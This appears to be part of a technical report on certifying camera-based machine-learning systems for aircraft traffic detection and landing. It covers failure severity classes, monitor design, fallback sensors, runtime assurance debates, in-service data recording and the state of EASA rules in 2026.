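EASA and Daedalean graded failures of the visual traffic detection system by their effect on the aircraft and its occupants. Cima and colleagues use aviation's usual classes. A Minor failure slightly reduces safety margins or slightly increases the crew's workload, and a Catastrophic one can destroy the aircraft. Major and Hazardous failures fall between the two. For large aeroplanes, the limits in certification guidance are about one Major failure in 100,000 flight hours, one Hazardous failure in 10 million and one Catastrophic failure in a billion. The limits for small aeroplanes are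 less strict.

The assessment covers a version that advises a pilot and an autonomous version, which sends the warning to another onboard system instead of a crew. In the table, a "threat" is another aircraft that could collide with this one.

| Failure | Pilot advisory | Autonomous |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of function with a warning, no threat | Minor | Minor |
| Loss of function with a warning, threat present | Minor | Hazardous |
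| Loss of function without a warning, no threat | Major | Hazardous |
| Loss of function without a warning, threat present | Hazardous | Catastrophic |
| Wrong output that the crew or another system recognises | Minor | Hazardous |
| Wrong output that nobody recognises, no threat | Major | Catastrophic |
| Wrong output that nobody recognises, threat present | Hazardous | Catastrophic |

With a pilot on board, a warning lowers the worst case from Hazardous to Minor, because the crew can look for traffic themselves. This grading assumes that a warned crew will be ready to look and that the flight manual gives them a procedure. The grades for unannounced failures assume that pilots stay as alert to traffic as they would be without the system, which is a strong assumption when the system may work well for hundreds of hours. In a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) warns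 that people may trust AI systems too much or too little.

Nobody on the autonomous aircraft is looking out of the window, and other systems may not find a threat in time. If a threat is present, the monitor's warning therefore lowers the severity class only from Catastrophic to Hazardous. The assessment takes no credit for air traffic control, which may not be available, or for collision avoidance equipment on the other aircraft. The autonomous aircraft therefore needs another way to detect traffic in addition to the monitor.

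On the autonomous aircraft, wrong output that another system recognises is graded Hazardous even without a threat, which looks too strict. An announced loss without a threat is graded only Minor, yet in both cases the detector is known to be unreliable and the aircraft has time to act.

The classes also indicate how good a monitor must be. Suppose low sun or a dirty lens makes the detector unusable once in 100 flight hours. If the monitor misses one in 20 of these losses, the detector is lost without warning once in 2,000 flight hours. To meet the large-aeroplane limit for a Major failure, the monitor could miss no more than one in 1,000.

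### Alerting the crew and withholding output

The aircraft should alert the crew only when rejections persist, not each time it rejects an image. At six images a second, the runway monitors described earlier wrongly rejected more than one image a second, and no pilot could respond to alerts at that rate. Designers can set a minimum time that rejections must last before an alert, but the wait leaves less time to react. In ViSafe's head-on tests, the system had 13 to 14 seconds to react, so a two-second wait would take up about a seventh of that time.

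Needless alerts are also a hazard. The traffic detection system switches itself off below 300 ft, and Cima and colleagues class a failure to switch off as Major. If the system stayed on, vehicles and aircraft on the ground could set off traffic alerts during take-off or landing, when the crew is busiest. A monitor that interrupted many approaches with warnings about image quality could have a similar effect.

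Withholding the detector's output without an alert can make matters worse. A traffic display with no symbols normally means that the system has found no traffic, and the pilot sees the same thing if the system blanks the display because of a bad image. A loss of detection that would have been Minor with a warning then goes unannounced. The display needs a separate sign that detection is unavailable. If local checks have rejected only a few tiles, it could mark that part of the sky as unwatched and keep showing traffic elsewhere.

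When the monitor flags a single detection as doubtful, the system can refer it to the pilot. Cima and colleagues show a display that enlarges the image of the detected object so the pilot can confirm at a glance that it is an aircraft. They point out that there is no equivalent check for an empty result, because a picture cannot easily prove that the detector missed nothing.

An autonomous aircraft has to decide for itself whether to act on a doubtful detection. A false detection of traffic could make it descend sharply near the ground, so unrecognised wrong output is classified as Catastrophic. But if the monitor withholds a correct detection, the aircraft loses its warning of a real collision threat. A compromise would be to keep the doubtful detection and forbid steep descents at low height, which limits the harm from a false detection without hiding a real aircraft.

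### Extrapolating from earlier images

The tracker can continue for a few seconds without new detections by assuming that the other aircraft keeps its course and speed. Cima and colleagues suggest using colour on the pilot's display to distinguish predicted positions from detected ones.

The prediction becomes unreliable when the other aircraft turns. With a sideways acceleration $a$, after $t$ seconds it is off the predicted path by about

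$$\Delta=\tfrac{1}{2}at^2$$

An aircraft in a steady turn at 30 degrees of bank accelerates at about 5.7 m/s². The error is then 3 m after one second, 25 m after three and about 70 m after five, several times the wingspan of a light aeroplane.

A landing system can extrapolate for longer because the runway does not move. It only has to track its own aircraft, using inertial sensors. If the speed estimate from those sensors is off by 0.5 m/s, the position estimate drifts by 2.5 m in five seconds. That hardly matters a mile from the runway but could matter just before touchdown.

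Extrapolation also needs an existing track. In ViSafe's head-on tests, the system would have had only 8 to 9 seconds to react to an aircraft that came into range at the start of a five-second gap. If the detector was making errors before the monitor detected a problem, the tracker extrapolates from incorrect positions. Tracking filters also usually assume that errors average zero, which may no longer be true once the aircraft enters fog.

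### Using other sensors

Another sensor can replace the camera for longer if it still works in the conditions that disable the camera. Cima and colleagues cite DO-365B, a drone standard that describes a system combining radar with two methods that rely on transponders, the radio units that identify an aircraft. In one method, ADS-B, aircraft broadcast their own positions, and in the other, the system interrogates the transponders of nearby aircraft.

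When an image is rejected, the aircraft can fall back on transponder-based methods, which work in glare and fog but miss aircraft without transponders. Detecting those aircraft is the main reason for adding a camera. Radar can also detect them, but it adds weight and uses more power. A thermal camera helps in the dark but, like an ordinary camera, has trouble in fog. A landing system can switch to satellite positioning, or to a radio landing aid if the airport has one.

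In normal operation, the system can also combine, or fuse, the sensors' measurements. For two measurements $x_1$ and $x_2$ of the same quantity with independent errors and standard deviations $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$, the usual estimate is

$$\hat x=\frac{x_1/\sigma_1^2+x_2/\sigma_2^2}{1/\sigma_1^2+1/\sigma_2^2}$$

Suppose the camera measures an aircraft at 10 degrees to the right with a standard deviation of 0.1 degrees, and the radar measures it at 12 degrees with a standard deviation of 1 degree. The fused estimate is 10.02 degrees, so the radar has almost no influence. This weighting is right if the camera is working. But if glare caused the camera's measurement, the fused estimate is almost as wrong as the camera's, unless a monitor removes the camera from the calculation.

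The same applies when the camera detects nothing. If radar detects an aircraft and the camera does not, a fusion system may dismiss the radar track as false. When the monitor has rejected the image, the system should keep the radar track, because the lack of a camera detection is not evidence that the sky is empty. A monitor can therefore help the system avoid missing an aircraft, even though it cannot find the aircraft itself.

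### Leaving the conditions

The aircraft can also fly out of the conditions that caused the rejection. This is easiest when a monitor for the operational design domain (ODD) rejected the image, because it identifies the limit that the aircraft exceeded. For example, if the bank angle was too large, the aircraft can level its wings. A high score from an autoencoder does not identify the cause, which could be fog, new terrain, or a problem that flying elsewhere would not fix, such as a dirty lens.

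Turning away from a low sun restores the image, but another aircraft hidden in the glare may now be outside the view of the traffic detection system's single camera. Leaving bad weather can take far longer than a tracker can extrapolate. At 50 m/s, an aircraft takes 100 seconds to cross a fog bank 5 km wide.

A landing aircraft can usually abandon the approach, climb and try again. This works if the cause of the rejection was brief, such as a reflection from a wet runway. If the cause was fog, the next approach may end the same way, and the aircraft needs enough fuel or battery charge to reach another landing site. A drone in an emergency cannot postpone its landing for long. In the earlier experiment, motion blur led a monitor to reject half of the safe landing zones, and that rate is more worrying in an emergency than it would be on a routine flight.

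### The dispute over backup functions

The most ambitious response is to hand control to a simpler function that engineers can verify by established methods. The standards body ASTM International describes this approach, called runtime assurance, in its standard F3269 for unmanned aircraft. As Cima and colleagues summarise the 2017 edition, it has four parts:

1. A complex function, which may be a neural network, flies the aircraft in normal conditions.
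2. A safety monitor watches for unsafe behaviour.
3. A switch disconnects the complex function when the monitor detects a problem.
4. A recovery function takes over and returns the aircraft to a safe state.

If engineers have thoroughly verified the last three parts, the complex function may need less assurance. That would be useful for neural networks, which are hard to verify. In the standard's example, the complex function is a human pilot, and a monitor and recovery system prevent flight into terrain. The method suits terrain well because terrain does not move and the aircraft can carry a map of it.

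Taxiing is another favourable case because the aircraft can stop. In the taxiing system described earlier, the monitor can stop the aircraft if any of its three checks indicates a problem. The brakes are simple, independent of the camera and already on board. But an aircraft stopped on a runway may be in the path of another. Frequent stops would also disrupt other traffic, and airlines and controllers might not accept them.

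An aircraft in flight cannot brake to a stop. For traffic avoidance, the recovery function would need the other aircraft's position, which the detector failed to provide. To recognise that the detector has missed an aircraft, the monitor would have to find that aircraft, so it may have to be as complex as the detector and as hard to verify. Cima and colleagues add that a pilot's ability to recognise some unsafe conditions could be harder to automate than the recovery function.

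They also object that a system built from safe parts can still be unsafe. The handover may cause unexpected behaviour, for example if the monitor switches back and forth while the aircraft is close to a limit. They compare the arrangement with the safety systems at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, where maintenance and testing set off the accidents. The comparison illustrates the danger but provides little evidence about aircraft.

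A short calculation shows why the fallback matters so much. Let $\lambda$ be the rate of dangerous detector failures per hour, $m$ the share that the monitor misses and $r$ the probability that the recovery fails. If every missed failure causes an accident, the accident rate is

$$\lambda\big(m+(1-m)\,r\big)$$

Suppose the detector fails dangerously once in 1,000 hours and the monitor misses 1 in 1,000 of those failures. If the aircraft responds to a detected failure by stopping on a taxiway, and stopping fails once in 10,000 attempts, there are about 1.1 accidents per million hours. A monitor that misses a tenth as many failures reduces that to 0.2. If the aircraft has to recover in flight instead, and recovery fails one time in ten, there are about 100 accidents per million hours, and the better monitor reduces that by less than 1%.

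Both sides want monitors but disagree about how much credit to give them. Cima and colleagues want the detector, the tracker and the out-of-distribution monitor to meet a high assurance level together, and they do not accept that putting a runtime assurance architecture around them justifies a lower level. EASA does not recognise the 2017 edition of the ASTM standard as an acceptable means of compliance. Cima and colleagues nevertheless leave the possibility of some credit to future work. The case for credit is good for functions such as taxiing, which have a simple and reliable fallback, but their objections are convincing for traffic detection.

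### Learning from recorded rejections

Rejected images are also useful after the flight, when engineers have time to find out what went wrong. In Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning (2024), EASA distinguishes three uses of recorded data:

- The aircraft's operator checks whether it is using the system safely and whether its safety measures work.
- The company that applied for approval looks for deviations from the system's expected behaviour in daily service.
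- Accident investigators reconstruct the sequence of events.

Only the third use normally needs a recorder that can survive a crash. Recording should start automatically, either before the system starts or at the same time. The data should show when each deviation happened, how severe it was, and what the inputs and outputs were during the deviation and, if possible, before it.

Storing every image is impractical. An uncompressed 12-megapixel colour image takes 36 megabytes, so six images a second would fill about 780 gigabytes an hour. A recorder could keep the rejected images and those from the few seconds before each rejection. Developers also need a random sample of accepted images to find errors the monitor missed.

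Keeping one accepted image in 1,000 gives about 22 images per flight hour. A fleet of 50 aircraft, each flying 500 hours a year, would collect about 540,000 images a year. At the rate Balduzzi and colleagues estimate, 20 annotators could label these in roughly three weeks. Software can also use other records, such as transponder data showing where some aircraft were, to search for occasions when the detector should have seen an aircraft but did not. Transponder data cannot reveal missed aircraft that have no transponders.

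Fleet data can reveal changes too small to notice on one aircraft. Suppose 2% of flights normally include a rejection that lasts more than ten seconds. One aircraft would average 0.4 such flights in every 20, so nobody would notice if the rate doubled. A fleet would average about 20 in every 1,000, with a standard deviation of 4.4 if flights are independent, so 40 would be a clear sign of change.

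The pattern of rejections often suggests their cause. An increase on a single aircraft suggests a problem with its camera or lens. If every aircraft in one region is affected, snow or a new crop may have changed how the terrain looks. A sudden rise across the fleet could follow a change to the image processing. EASA gives drift in the input distribution as an example of what developers should look for, because it can invalidate the performance they measured before approval.

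The quickest remedy is often to narrow the declared conditions. If low sun causes the errors, the developer could raise the minimum sun angle for landing from 5 to 10 degrees while it works on a new version. Retraining takes longer and in effect produces a new detector, so developers have to repeat the tests and recalculate any monitor limits that depend on the detector's internal values. They also need to check whether accuracy has dropped in other conditions, as when training on fog made a drone detector less accurate under clear skies. Any rejected images used for training cannot also serve as an independent test.

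Each new version then needs approval before it flies, so a problem that engineers discover one winter may still be present the next. EASA's September 2026 paper lists change management among the evidence authorities should consider and notes that AI systems may be sensitive to model updates.

### What EASA asks developers to do

Issue 02 of the concept paper sets numbered objectives. For many of them, it also gives an anticipated means of compliance (MOC), a way of meeting the objective that EASA expects to accept. The paper is not binding, and EASA describes it as a first set of usable objectives rather than definitive guidance.

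| Item | What the developer should do |
|---|---|
| SA-01 | Assess safety, including whatever is specific to machine learning |
| MOC SA-01-3 | Detect inputs outside the declared conditions and keep operation safe when they occur |
| MOC SA-01-5 | Reduce aleatory uncertainty as far as practical and assess its effect on the whole system |
| MOC SA-01-7 | Use performance metrics that give conservative estimates of failure probabilities |
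| EXP-04 | Provide an indication of confidence in the output |
| EXP-05 | Monitor whether inputs stay within the ODD, in both range and distribution |
| EXP-06 | Monitor whether outputs stay within the specified performance limits |
| EXP-07 | Monitor whether confidence stays within its specified limits |
| EXP-08 | Record the results of these three monitors |
| EXP-09 | Provide the means to record and retrieve data that explain the system's behaviour |

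EASA treats inputs outside the learned component's ODD differently from those outside the whole system's operational domain. If dirt covers one of two cameras, that camera's images are outside the ODD, but the system may still do its job with the other camera. If an aircraft approved only for visual flight enters cloud, the system is outside its operational domain. EASA accepts that the system cannot perform its intended function there, and expects monitoring, alerts and procedures to keep the flight safe.

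The objective on input monitoring is hard to meet because a monitor can check a single image's brightness against a range, but a distribution describes many images. Ten approaches in a row towards a low sun could each be within the limits, even if the training data assumed far fewer of them. Part of this objective probably has to be met by analysing fleet data on the ground. Monitoring the output is also difficult, because the true position of an unseen aircraft is unknown in flight.

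Estimating the residual risk, which is the risk left after all other measures, requires converting a detector's error rate into a probability of failure per flight hour. A camera taking six images a second takes 21,600 an hour, so an error rate of 1 in 1,000 means about 22 errors an hour. These may cause no failures or several, depending on how they cluster and how the tracker handles them. EASA acknowledges that relating machine-learning probabilities to safety analysis is challenging, and asks developers to add margins for the difference between performance in development and on unseen data.

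For now, EASA will also accept only applications whose learned components contain no items at development assurance level A or B, and it does not allow developers to lower the level of items within those components. The levels run from A, the strictest, to E. A Catastrophic failure normally calls for level A and a Hazardous one for level B.

This limit matters even for the traffic system that only advises a pilot, because its worst failures are Hazardous. The public edition of the report by Cima and colleagues omits the assurance levels for confidentiality, so readers can't tell from it how Daedalean intended to resolve this. The autonomous version is further beyond the limit because its failures can be Catastrophic. It also falls outside Issue 02, which covers AI that assists people (Level 1) or works in a team with them (Level 2).

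### Rules and approvals as of autumn 2026

EASA is still preparing its binding rules. The agency published its first proposal, Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. EASA describes it as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, written in response to the European Union's AI Act. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not yet published its responses in September.

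EASA's first proposal on artificial intelligence is general. *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that a second would follow in 2026 to apply the framework to the rules for each area of aviation. In September, AVweb still described the second proposal as a future step. It matters more for a camera on an aircraft because it should connect the general requirements with the rules EASA uses to certify aircraft.

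EASA released Proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper in June 2026 and took comments until 12 August. The new issue extends the paper to advanced automation (Level 3), in which the human user may be remote or absent (EASA, 2026). An autonomous aircraft that acts on camera detections would probably fall into this category.

SAE International and its European counterpart EUROCAE are jointly writing a more detailed standard, ARP6983/ED-324, for developing and approving aviation systems that use machine learning. EUROCAE invited comments on a draft from 1 August to mid-September 2025 (*Open Consultation for ED-324*, 2025). EUROCAE's *WG-114* page gave the committee's target date as 31 December 2026, while SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) presentation gave June 2026.

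The committee gave that presentation at an FAA technical meeting, so the FAA is following the work. The FAA's 2026 study of runway alignment examines a hypothetical learned system at level A, which EASA does not yet accept. The study does not commit the FAA to approving such a system.

Developers can apply for approval before the rules are final. EASA says it already applies its first two concept papers to certification projects through special conditions, requirements for designs that existing rules do not adequately cover. CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper* reports that Guillaume Soudain, EASA's AI programme manager, expected that an AI-based traffic detection system might be certified early in 2026, with continuous safety assessment once in service.

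That forecast does not establish that the certification took place. EASA's September 2026 paper describes AI as moving into practical aviation applications and lists the agency's recent work, but it mentions no certified vision detector. Because the paper is an overview and not a register of approvals, this omission is only weak evidence that no such detector has been approved.
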